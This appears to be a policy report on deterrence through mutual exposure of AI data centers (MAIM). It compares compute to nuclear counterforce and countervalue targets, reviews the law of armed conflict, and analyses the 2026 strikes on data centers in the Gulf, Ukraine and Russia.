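McNamara began retreating almost at once. Shapley (1993) writes in *Promise and Power* that the British and French were outraged because they thought Washington wanted to end their independent control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet government would not cooperate either, and insisted publicly that its missiles would hit American and European cities in any nuclear war. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, thought it had good reason to say this whether or not it was true. The Soviet Union had fewer missiles, and their very large warheads suited cities better than silos, so even hinting that it might spare cities would have weakened its deterrent. By the mid-1960s McNamara was measuring deterrence by "assured destruction", the ability to destroy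 a set share of the Soviet population and industry even after a surprise attack. This measure grouped industry with people, whereas SAC had grouped part of it with air bases.

### The disputed middle

McNamara's speech covered military forces and civilians but not the factories, power stations and refineries that serve both. Official usage never settled whether these were counterforce or countervalue targets, and a tank factory could be classed as either. Kristensen and colleagues list "war-supporting industry" among typical counterforce targets, but a Pentagon handbook they quote defines countervalue targets to include "industries, resources, and/or institutions contributing to the enemy's war effort".

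American nuclear guidance from 1974 called for moderate damage to about 70 percent of each enemy's war-supporting economy. The National Security Archive describes another set of instructions in which a single task, code-named CHARLIE, covered both the nuclear weapons in Soviet and Chinese cities and 70 percent of urban industry. By 1991 war-supporting industry, which included refineries and power plants, was one of four broad categories of American nuclear target, alongside nuclear forces, leadership and other military forces. Kristensen and colleagues think these categories still largely hold, so a power station can apparently be a nuclear target even though the Biden administration's 2024 guidance explicitly rejected a countervalue approach.

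Classifying a refinery as a military or civilian target would have made little difference to the people living near it. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated the effects of a hypothetical attack on Soviet refineries and oil storage with 73 warheads. The attack would have destroyed 73 percent of Soviet refining capacity and killed between 836,000 and 1,458,000 people, even though killing people was not one of its aims.

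Command centers direct the enemy's forces, so they are plainly military, but a government needs someone on the other side who can order a ceasefire. The 1974 guidance therefore told planners to spare the enemy's highest command in some attacks.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, tried in 2003 and 2004 to rename countervalue targeting "critical infrastructure targeting". Many military lawyers considered countervalue attacks illegal, which made a new name attractive. Other commands objected that infrastructure was only one part of countervalue targeting. The Joint Staff ended the argument by deleting the whole section from the draft manual.

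Some analysts have tried to treat industry that supports a war as a separate category, between military forces and civilian assets. In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists proposed aiming a much smaller American nuclear force at infrastructure that supports war industry, and analyzed twelve Russian refineries, metal works and power stations as example targets. In 2023 Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter suggested targeting only conventional forces and war-supporting industry. Their plan would spare a rival's nuclear weapons and leaders, so the rival would have less reason to keep its missiles ready for immediate launch.

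If they are right, a country can threaten a rival's war industry without tempting the rival to strike first. That would support agreed exposure if AI compute were like other war industry. But an arms factory adds to military power slowly, so a rival loses little by leaving it standing for another month. A rival would risk more by waiting to attack a data center that might soon produce a decisive weapon. Such a data center has no missiles to launch and few civilians depend on it, so it doesn't fit neatly as either a counterforce or a countervalue target.

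### Four questions and five sites

The effects of attacking a particular data center matter more than whether it is labeled military or civilian. Most of those effects depend on what the site does for its owner's armed forces now, what it could do for them later, what civilians would lose without it, and what an attacker would gain.

If armed forces depend on a site, its loss may weaken the owner's retaliation. If civilians depend on it, the owner has a strong reason to avoid provoking an attack. How tempted a rival would be to attack the site, even if it expected no attack itself, depends on how the site could be used later and what the rival would gain. The table applies the questions to five imaginary sites.

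| What the site does | Military use now | Military use later | Civilian loss | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves consumer chatbots | Little | Large, if the owner reassigns the chips | Inconvenience and lost work | Economic harm, and fewer chips in reserve |
| Runs hospitals and banks | Little | Modest | Severe | Disruption and a means of coercion |
| Hosts military planning tools | Large | Large | Small, unless civilians share the site | Slower and poorer enemy operations |
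| Trains a model expected to automate AI research | None | Possibly decisive | Almost none | Time |
| Holds finished weights that exist elsewhere too | Depends on what it is running | The next model, and more copies of this one | Depends on what it is running | Fewer copies, but the model survives |

An attack on a data center that runs consumer chatbots would annoy millions of people and cost businesses money, but the owner could shift some of the work to other sites. More AI computing may come to be of this kind. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that, from 2027, running models will use more energy than training them, though the paper notes that other researchers find the trend unclear. A rival worried about superintelligence would also see chatbot servers as a reserve, because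 a government that had lost its main training site could seize them and hand them to its leading AI laboratory.

A data center that serves hospitals and banks comes closest to a city as a target. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 widely disrupted local banking, according to an analysis from Georgia Tech. Hospital records and bank accounts run mostly on ordinary processors, which are little use for training large AI models, so a rival would have less reason to fear how the site might be used later. Backups reduce the site's value as a hostage, and a responsible hospital or bank will have them.

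**Military planning tools.** The US armed forces have used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis and operational support, notably in Venezuela and Iran. According to the Georgia Tech analysis, this work usually runs on a secure Amazon cloud. Destroying a data center that hosts it could hamper military operations immediately, which makes it the clearest military target of the five. Unlike a strike on a missile silo, though, such an attack would probably leave the owner's nuclear weapons unaffected.

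A site training a model to automate AI research does nothing for any army today. It may also have no customers, in which case civilians would hardly notice its loss. Judged by its present effects, it is a poor target as either a military force or a civilian asset, yet it is the site that MAIM's proponents most want rivals to be able to reach. An attack would delay the project, but the attacker might not know whether the model would have been a disappointment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that visible chips and data centers probably do not give an accurate forecast of what a project will achieve.

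If a model's weights have been copied elsewhere, the model would survive an attack on the data center. Much of Iran's enriched uranium may have survived in the same way in 2025, since inspectors could not account for it after Israel and the United States bombed the plants that had produced it. Operators also save the state of a training run at regular intervals and can store these *checkpoints* at other sites. An attack in the last week of training might then destroy only a few hours of work, although the owner would have to find enough chips elsewhere to finish. A rival that fears a particular model therefore has the most to gain by attacking before a usable copy leaves the building, and has a reason to attack sooner if it can't tell when that will happen.

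### A change of software

A data center could switch from civilian to military work within a week. Its operator can move customers' traffic to other sites, load different weights and connect new users. The same chips could answer schoolchildren's questions on Monday and sort bombing targets by Friday, while satellite photographs would show the same roof on both days. Nobody can convert a missile silo to civilian use or a city into a bomber base that quickly, and even the American car factories that switched to tanks and aircraft in 1942 took months to retool.

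Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, give a similar example in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). A 3D printer can switch from making prosthetics to making fighter-jet parts when someone loads a different file.

Switching a data center from civilian to military use is not always easy. A very large training run needs fast connections between its chips, which a site built to serve customers may lack. Armed forces want secure buildings and vetted staff. The United States also generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country or on military premises, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. In peacetime, getting the necessary approvals could take much longer than loading the software, but a government could waive most of its rules in an emergency.

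This flexibility makes it hard for an owner to reassure a rival. Even if the rival believes that a campus serves only chatbots, it might worry that this could change by next week. A list of protected sites would therefore not be enough to keep civilian data centers out of a conflict over AI. Each side would need to know what the other's chips were doing and to learn quickly when that changed. Brookings sees the same difficulty in decisions about building American data centers abroad, where the risks depend partly on the workloads each site runs.

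### Three ways to classify compute

The case for calling compute *countervalue* rests mainly on economics. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Most of the data centers' customers are civilians. Like losing a city, losing the data centers would hurt a country badly without stopping any of its missiles from launching.

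SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, makes a legal case for treating compute as a civilian asset. It argues that data centers should not be lawful targets, and that governments and companies must take precautions to keep them from becoming ones. MAIM's proponents rely on a strategic version of this view when they compare exposed data centers to cities under the ABM Treaty. But nobody seems to have argued outright that AI compute is a countervalue target.

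The money spent on data centers shows that their owners value them, but not that a rival would leave them standing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also say that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and they want democracies to use a brief opportunity to pull ahead. A Chinese official who agreed with them would have trouble seeing an American data center as just another part of the economy.

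Others emphasise the military uses of compute, which would make it a *counterforce* target. The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same status as factories that build bombs and warplanes, because the companies that own them work so closely with the Pentagon. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) raises the concern that armed forces increasingly use AI to support attack decisions while running it on infrastructure that civilians also need. If an army relies on AI to find its targets, an enemy has the same reason to destroy its chips as its radar.

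This argument is strong for sites that host military tools but weak for most others. The Intercept acknowledged that outsiders did not know whether the Amazon sites that Iran struck had any military use. These writers also do not use "counterforce" in its narrower nuclear sense, which refers to attacks on an enemy's ability to retaliate. No author seems to have claimed that destroying today's AI data centers would disarm a nuclear power.

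A third possibility is that compute is *potential force*, closer to a uranium enrichment plant than to a city or a missile. Such a plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Enriching uranium for a power station also takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Destroying the plant would leave its owner's existing forces untouched, but a rival might still bomb it to keep the owner from building nuclear weapons.

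Nobody appears to have proposed potential force as a strategic category for compute, though several authors come close. Hendrycks and Khoja compare maiming attacks to American action against Iran's nuclear development. Alcala and Nasu call objects with latent military potential "dual-purpose," even when no army is using them, and include some data centers in that category. Schelling's nuclear factories, which two disarmed superpowers would race to destroy, also have latent military potential.

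The comparison with uranium enrichment has limits. Few civilians depend on an enrichment plant from hour to hour, but a large data center may serve millions. Inspectors can measure how close a uranium sample is to bomb grade, but they have no comparable test for how close a half-trained model is to automating AI research. Physicists have also known since 1945 that enough highly enriched uranium makes a bomb, while nobody can be sure what the next training run will produce.

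For a site training a model to automate AI research, "potential force" is a better description than "military force" or "civilian asset." But it is a poor description of compute in general. If every building full of AI chips counts as a possible weapon, so do the servers that run chatbots, and a rival could justify attacking almost anything. The term is useful only to the extent that governments can distinguish a site that might produce something dangerous within weeks from one that could do so only in principle.

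It also bodes badly for agreed exposure, because a site that a rival would be glad to see destroyed makes a poor hostage.

### How lawyers classify data centers

Under the law of armed conflict, an object is either civilian, in which case nobody may attack it, or a *military objective*. The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but Just Security describes the definition as universally accepted. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

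The criteria that usually matter for data centers are "use", meaning what the site does now, and "purpose", meaning what its owner intends to do with it later. Just Security's legal analysis finds the first part of the test, effective contribution, fairly easy to meet. A data center meets it by storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or powering military AI. The site itself must serve the armed forces or be certain to do so in future, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough.

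The military advantage of an attack must also be more than speculative, and an attacker in doubt should generally presume that the site is civilian. A data center is not a target just because it once trained a military model. If the finished weights are already in use elsewhere, the site is protected unless it is doing more military work or will do so.

Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" more broadly. They argue that a data center may qualify before any army has used it, and that either a contract for military use or the equipment's capabilities, such as exceptional processing power that could run battlefield simulations, can be sufficient evidence of what the enemy intends. Almost any large AI data center has a great deal of processing power. But they warn that potential for military use alone creates no presumption that a site is a lawful target, and that the attacker may gain too little if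 the enemy has other machines that could do the same job.

The US military's manual goes further. Mark Lattimer, director of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that it covers an object's "intended or possible use in the future". He thinks this part of the definition is the most ambiguous, since an attacker has to guess what the enemy intends. A laboratory training a commercial model to automate AI research would probably be civilian under the narrow reading, even in wartime, but under the broad one an attacker might argue that an enemy government was bound to use such a model for military purposes.

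These disagreements matter more because attacks on shared infrastructure have become common. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note in a 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article that most histories of the practice start with the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces bombed Iraq's power grid and bridges. They find that the United States has played a critical part in widening the range of such targets. Lattimer observes that the United States has also condemned Russian attacks on Ukraine's power supply, for which the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants.

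Lawyers also disagree about how to count damage to a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. They agree that military use can make the whole building a military objective. An attacker must then judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible building as part of that harm, but the United States and Israel do not. On their view, an army deciding whether to burn a thousand racks of hospital records to destroy one rack of military intelligence could leave the hospital racks themselves out of the calculation.

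On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, for example among patients who lose critical care. Inconvenience does not count, so the law gives little weight to people losing access to their bank accounts for a week. An attacker may have trouble learning which hospitals a data center serves, since operators rarely publish that.

Just Security's analysis holds that when several sites store the same military data, striking one still offers a definite advantage, but a small one that may not justify much civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu think the advantage may be too small for the site to qualify as a military objective at all. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raises the further question of whether engineers who keep such a site running could lose their protection as civilians.

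Lawyers differ over particular attacks. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's analysis reached no final conclusion because too little was publicly known about what the data centers were doing.

### Lawful targets can still be destabilising

A government considering a peacetime strike on a rival's AI project would first have to determine whether it could lawfully use force at all. The United Nations Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and most international lawyers reject preventive attacks on a threat that isn't imminent. The rules on targets are separate and apply equally to both sides once there is an armed conflict, so a data center could be a lawful target even if the war was started unlawfully.

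Even a lawful attack in a lawful war can be dangerous, because lawyers and strategists judge targets by different standards. The military advantage that makes a missile silo a lawful target also makes it tempting to strike first. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argued in War on the Rocks that if China or Russia feared large attacks on their nuclear forces during a conventional war, they might use nuclear weapons before losing them. The threat to cities, by contrast, was supposed to keep the peace, even though a city full of civilians is an unlawful target.

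Legal advice for data centers is that governments should, where feasible, keep military computing separate from civilian services. South Korea has a separate military data center, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Separation helps protect hospital patients and bank customers. But an attacker has less reason to spare a site that runs only military AI, because destroying it would harm fewer civilians and do more damage to the owner's forces.

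A government could try to deter a rival by threatening to wreck the computers that run its shops, banks and chatbots, much as nuclear powers threatened each other's cities. Carrying out the threat would be illegal if those computers served no military purpose. Lattimer points out that the attack might still be illegal even if there were a military target among them, because the International Criminal Court has held that an attack directed at civilians is a crime even if it also serves a military aim.

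## Attacks on data centers in 2026

Two wars in 2026 provide the best evidence so far of what governments do when they can reach an enemy's data centers. Iran attacked Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, and Russia and Ukraine wrecked each other's data centers in September and October. All the attackers also had data centers that an enemy could hit, so if exposure alone made governments careful, there should be some sign of it in these wars.

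### Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the sites, disrupted their power and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Banks in the UAE, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem lost services.

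Iran has given more than one reason for the strikes. In Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), the state broadcaster calls them retaliation for the American and Israeli attack. Fars, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said in March that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role such centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. A drone strike is a poor way to find that out, so Fars was probably trying to present the site as a military target.

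Threats followed in March, when Tasnim, another news agency close to the Guards, listed offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir as possible targets. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its first tenant. Emirati leaders had unveiled the project during a visit by President Trump in May 2025. It would have been several times larger than any AI data center now running.

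In March a strike also reportedly hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank with close ties to Iran's armed forces. If American or Israeli forces hit it deliberately, they did so even though Iran had just shown that it could reach American data centers worth far more.

On 21 July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). They called this a response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran (Williams, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, 2026). The claim of destruction came only from Iran, and it is unclear how much damage the missiles did beyond what the drones had done in March.

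More than six months after the March attacks, one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had not said when it would finish repairs (the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, 2026). In September the company admitted that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported permanent losses in both the UAE and Bahrain. By September, most customers had recovered using backups or data they could still copy.

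Iran may have done more harm to planned AI data centers than to the sites it hit. The Amazon sites sold cloud services and were not training the most advanced models, whereas the planned Abu Dhabi complex was much bigger and could have trained them. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the complex, according to people who spoke to the Journal, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes reports that the whole project was under review. A few drones may have slowed the project by showing investors the risk of building there.

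### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Until the autumn, data centers were minor military targets in the Russia-Ukraine war. In February 2026, Ukrainian drones hit one in the Russian-occupied town of Prymorsk, along with an airbase in Crimea and an electrical substation. The Ukrainian drone forces said that strikes on such infrastructure "disrupt command and logistics", according to Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (2026).

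Russia began a much larger campaign in mid-September. On the night of 23–24 September, its forces hit Kyiv data centers used by several internet companies, a day after reports of similar damage. On 25 September they damaged a Datagroup data center in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. A Cosmonova site had to shut down the next day, interrupting broadcasts by several television channels. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that 100,000 households had their internet disrupted.

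These buildings were in a crowded capital, and strikes on the city killed people that week. On 27 September, Russian forces struck one data center twice and injured three people, including two children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). By early October, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

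Russia's Defense Ministry said on 26 September that the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". Four days later it made a similar claim about a Kyiv site belonging to the company De Novo, which it called one of the main points where the Ukrainian military exchanged internet traffic (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military*, 2026). Between the two statements, the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!" (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). The post jokes about civilians losing the internet, which fits badly with the ministry's claim that it was targeting military intelligence.

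The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting, saw an economic motive. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), the institute judged on 25 September that the Kremlin was having setbacks on the battlefield and looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine, including by weakening its economy.

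### Ukraine's reply

Ukraine first targeted Yandex, which provides search, email, maps, taxis and cloud computing to millions of Russians. Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers in four days and then attacked data centers belonging to two other owners.

| Date | Site | Owner | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire, and all operations halted |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules disabled |
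| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site offline |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank | Operations not disrupted, according to the bank |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Little disclosed |

Kyiv called the Yandex attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian security official, wrote "Two can play that game" hours after the first attack.

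The Sasovo strike cut connections to Yandex's network to around 70 percent of normal, according to an internet monitoring group's measurements reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites, but two of those soon caught fire or went offline too. The company had rehearsed for losing one data center but had not prepared to lose its three most important ones in four days, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). The outages disrupted banking, online shopping, navigation and ride-hailing, and commercial courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings because they could not reach their databases.

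Most of the experts in that report expected repairs to take months, if not years. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reports that Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, though the outlet has ties to the Ukrainian government and a motive to report Russian difficulties. President Zelenskyy's suggestion that the attacks had reduced the activity of automated social media accounts was shakier, and others soon disputed it.

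The Sasovo and Balakovo sites are the most relevant to this report. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Lyapunov and Chervonenkis, which the company uses to train neural networks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Nobody outside the company knew at the time whether the fire had damaged them. They use Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia will struggle to replace. The Balakovo site was a major Sberbank data center and AI hub, still under construction, as the bank's first deputy chief executive confirmed in The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026). The attack there killed one person and damaged homes.

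Since October, most of the news has been about the aftermath of the attacks. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 11 November 2026) reported that the Ukrainian attacks had worsened the problems of a Russian AI industry already short of chips and electricity. In mid-October, during a pause in the Gulf fighting, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

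### What the attackers wanted

An attacker might hit a data center to weaken the enemy's forces, hurt its economy, or retaliate. Governments' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives. Claiming that a building handles military data also amounts to claiming that it is a lawful target, so Russia had reason to say so whatever its actual motive. The choice and timing of targets are better evidence.

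Retaliation best explains the March attacks in the Gulf. They came one day after the bombing of Iran began, and Iran's reason for the July strike was also retaliation. Economic pressure was probably also a motive, since the UAE had spent years persuading Washington to sell it advanced chips and had staked much of its future on them. The evidence for a military motive is weak. The Georgia Tech analysis noted that American forces have used AI tools that run on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has shown that the three Gulf sites ran any of these tools.

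Russia's motive is harder to determine. Ukraine's army relies heavily on networked data, and some of it may well have passed through commercial data centers in Kyiv, so a military motive can't be ruled out. Russia also attacked Ukraine's power grid throughout the war, partly to wear down civilians, and the attacks on data centers look like an extension of that campaign. Russia could have had both aims, and its planners may not have distinguished between them.

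Ukraine openly retaliated, but it had also been attacking the Russian economy for months, including oil refineries and the warehouses of Russia's largest online retailers. A Yandex data center was a similar economic target. It would have been attractive even if Russia had not attacked Kyiv's data centers, although Ukraine might not have struck it in the same week.

Some evidence suggests that Ukraine also wanted to hold back Russian AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the October strikes as apparently aimed at Moscow's plans to develop the technology. The Yandex strikes do not prove this, because anyone who wanted to cause the most disruption would have picked the same three sites. Balakovo is better evidence. An unfinished data center serves few customers, so the main reason to hit it was to deny Russia future computing power. But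 Ukraine may have wanted to destroy it simply because it was an expensive asset of a state-owned bank.

If Ukraine did mean to delay Russian AI, the Balakovo attack was a preventive strike on future computing power, and the closest any attack has come to maiming as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term. But Ukraine was not worried about Russian superintelligence. A university close to the Kremlin has estimated that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race.

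### Whether exposure restrained anyone

Russia's decision to attack Ukraine's data centers in September is the most useful test, because Russia had so much to lose. Its laws required companies to keep their data inside the country, while Ukraine had moved critical data to servers in allied European states. Ukrainian drones had been reaching deep into Russia long before the autumn, and in February they flew more than 1,700 kilometres to hit a refinery. Russian leaders therefore knew, or should have known, that an enemy with a record of retaliation could reach their data centers. They attacked anyway, and Russia began losing its own data centers a little over three weeks later.

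In the model of two rivals, Russia resembles the state with more compute, which should wait unless it is nearly sure of being attacked. Perhaps Russian leaders were nearly sure, because after the attacks on refineries and warehouses they assumed that Ukraine would eventually attack the data centers whatever Russia did. They may also have trusted their air defences, which were spread across a very large country, or they may never have thought about Yandex when they chose targets in Kyiv. No public evidence shows which explanation is right, but the difference matters for agreed exposure. Hostages can't restrain a government that overlooks them, while a government that expected to lose them anyway might have behaved differently if it had believed they could be kept safe.

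Ukraine had little reason to hold back by October. Schelling points out that a hostage is useful only while it is intact, and Russia had already wrecked many of the data centers it might have threatened. Much of what mattered most was abroad. Russia's threat also came without what Schelling calls a promise, since Ukrainians did not expect Russia to spare whatever was left in return for restraint. Asked about the September strikes, Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said that all infrastructure had been at risk before and would stay at risk until the war ended.

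The Gulf attacks are less informative about Iran, the attacker, than about the United States, because Iran has few data centers of comparable value and was already under heavy bombardment. American companies had put expensive data centers within easy range of Iran, and the American government still attacked Iran. The data centers were poor hostages because they belonged to a private company and stood in the UAE and Bahrain, so much of the harm fell on Emirati banks and their customers, who had no say in the decision to bomb. Probably no one in Washington thought of the data centers as hostages before 1 March, either.

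That may have changed. Iran's warning in October named data centers as targets if the fighting resumed, which implied that Iran would leave them alone otherwise. This is how a hostage is supposed to work. If the pause lasts, though, it will be very hard to say how much the data centers contributed, because both governments would lose so much else by going back to war.

### What a war can't test

All of these governments were at war before they attacked a data center, which weakens the comparison with a peacetime rivalry. In the model, *K*, the losses from the wider conflict that an attack would start, helps hold a state back. A state that is already fighting already bears most of those losses. If two states have equal compute and retaliation is likely, each would strike once it put its chance of being attacked above 69 percent. Setting *K* to zero lowers that threshold to about 36 percent,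 and few governments in the middle of a war would put the chance lower than that. So exposure could fail to restrain Russia or Iran and still restrain two countries at peace. This explanation is weaker for Russia if it was the state with much more to lose, because its threshold would fall only from 90 percent to 86.

The attackers also had less to gain than they would in a race to superintelligence. Most of the sites were cloud facilities, and even the ones with AI chips were small by American standards. The Ukrainian company that made the drones used at Kaluga called that site Yandex's largest and gave its design capacity as 63 megawatts (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026), about a twentieth of the IT power at Colossus 2. Nobody attacked to stop a rival from gaining a decisive and permanent advantage, which would be the main reason to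 attack in a race to superintelligence. The wars of 2026 therefore make attacks look easier to decide on than they would be in peacetime, but they lack the motive that most worries the proponents of MAIM.

The 2026 attacks also cover only the upper part of the escalation ladder. The attackers used drones and missiles and were mostly willing to take credit, so these cases include none of the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer.

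Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, yet both attacked data centers belonging to a nuclear power or its companies without provoking a nuclear response. A large nuclear arsenal evidently doesn't deter attacks on data centers by an enemy that is already being bombed and has decided to keep fighting. An American or Chinese leader considering a first strike on the other country's chips would be in a different position, because the two countries are at peace and a strike could start a nuclear war.

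## Whether mutual exposure would deter a race to superintelligence

None of the attackers in 2026 was trying to stop a race to superintelligence, so the claim that exposed data centers would prevent one is still supported only by argument. Hendrycks and Khoja defended it at length in September 2025, but conceded that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state would disable a rival's project because it had become dangerous, even if the rival had attacked nobody.

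This makes MAIM a form of deterrence by denial, and the comparison with hostages fits it poorly. Threatening a hostage deters its owner from some separate action. Soviet leaders, for example, were supposed to leave Western Europe alone for fear of losing Moscow. Under MAIM, the forbidden project itself is at risk. Similarly, a town council might discourage unlicensed building by demolishing whatever goes up. The builder loses the house and the money spent on it, but nothing else.

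Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether it has the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven such features, including clear attribution and a retaliatory force that survives attack, and find none of them clearly present. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that expects sabotage has reason not to race even if it could never prove who was responsible. They also argue that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can verify each other's conduct, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to hold for generations.

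Without the nuclear comparison, the case for exposure comes down to five claims:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Rivals can disable an exposed project before it succeeds.
3. The racing state knows this.
4. It therefore holds back.
5. Its rivals then leave it alone.

Participants in the debate have mostly ignored the last claim, but a state has little reason to hold back if its rivals will attack its data centers anyway.

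### How threatening a lone superintelligence would be

MAIM's proponents fear that a state with the only superintelligence could outpace its rivals' weapons research and perhaps neutralise their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful intent.

Nuclear forces may be harder to neutralise than this suggests. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Delaney thinks more speculative ways of disabling an arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, but they doubt that anyone can settle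 the matter in advance, and compare people speculating about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Other critics doubt that any state would get far enough ahead. In the spring of 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that even then, states would often need years to turn it into a practical advantage, because people would still have to test the discoveries and manufacture the goods.

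One of MAIM's defenders, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, agreed that the danger lies in the gap between countries. But a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability if research speeds up, and there is some evidence that it has. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At double the speed, a rival six months behind has as much ground to make up as one a year behind had before. This is well short of the tenfold acceleration that worries MAIM's proponents, but it weakens the argument that six months is a comfortable gap.

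Deterrence depends most on what governments believe. China won't attack American data centers to prevent something its leaders regard as science fiction. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that Beijing is giving higher priority to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, but that AGI isn't the guiding goal there that it is in Silicon Valley.

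Delaney nevertheless gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He means that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He expects Chinese leaders to become much more aware of the danger as AI's effects grow.

### Stopping a project or slowing it down

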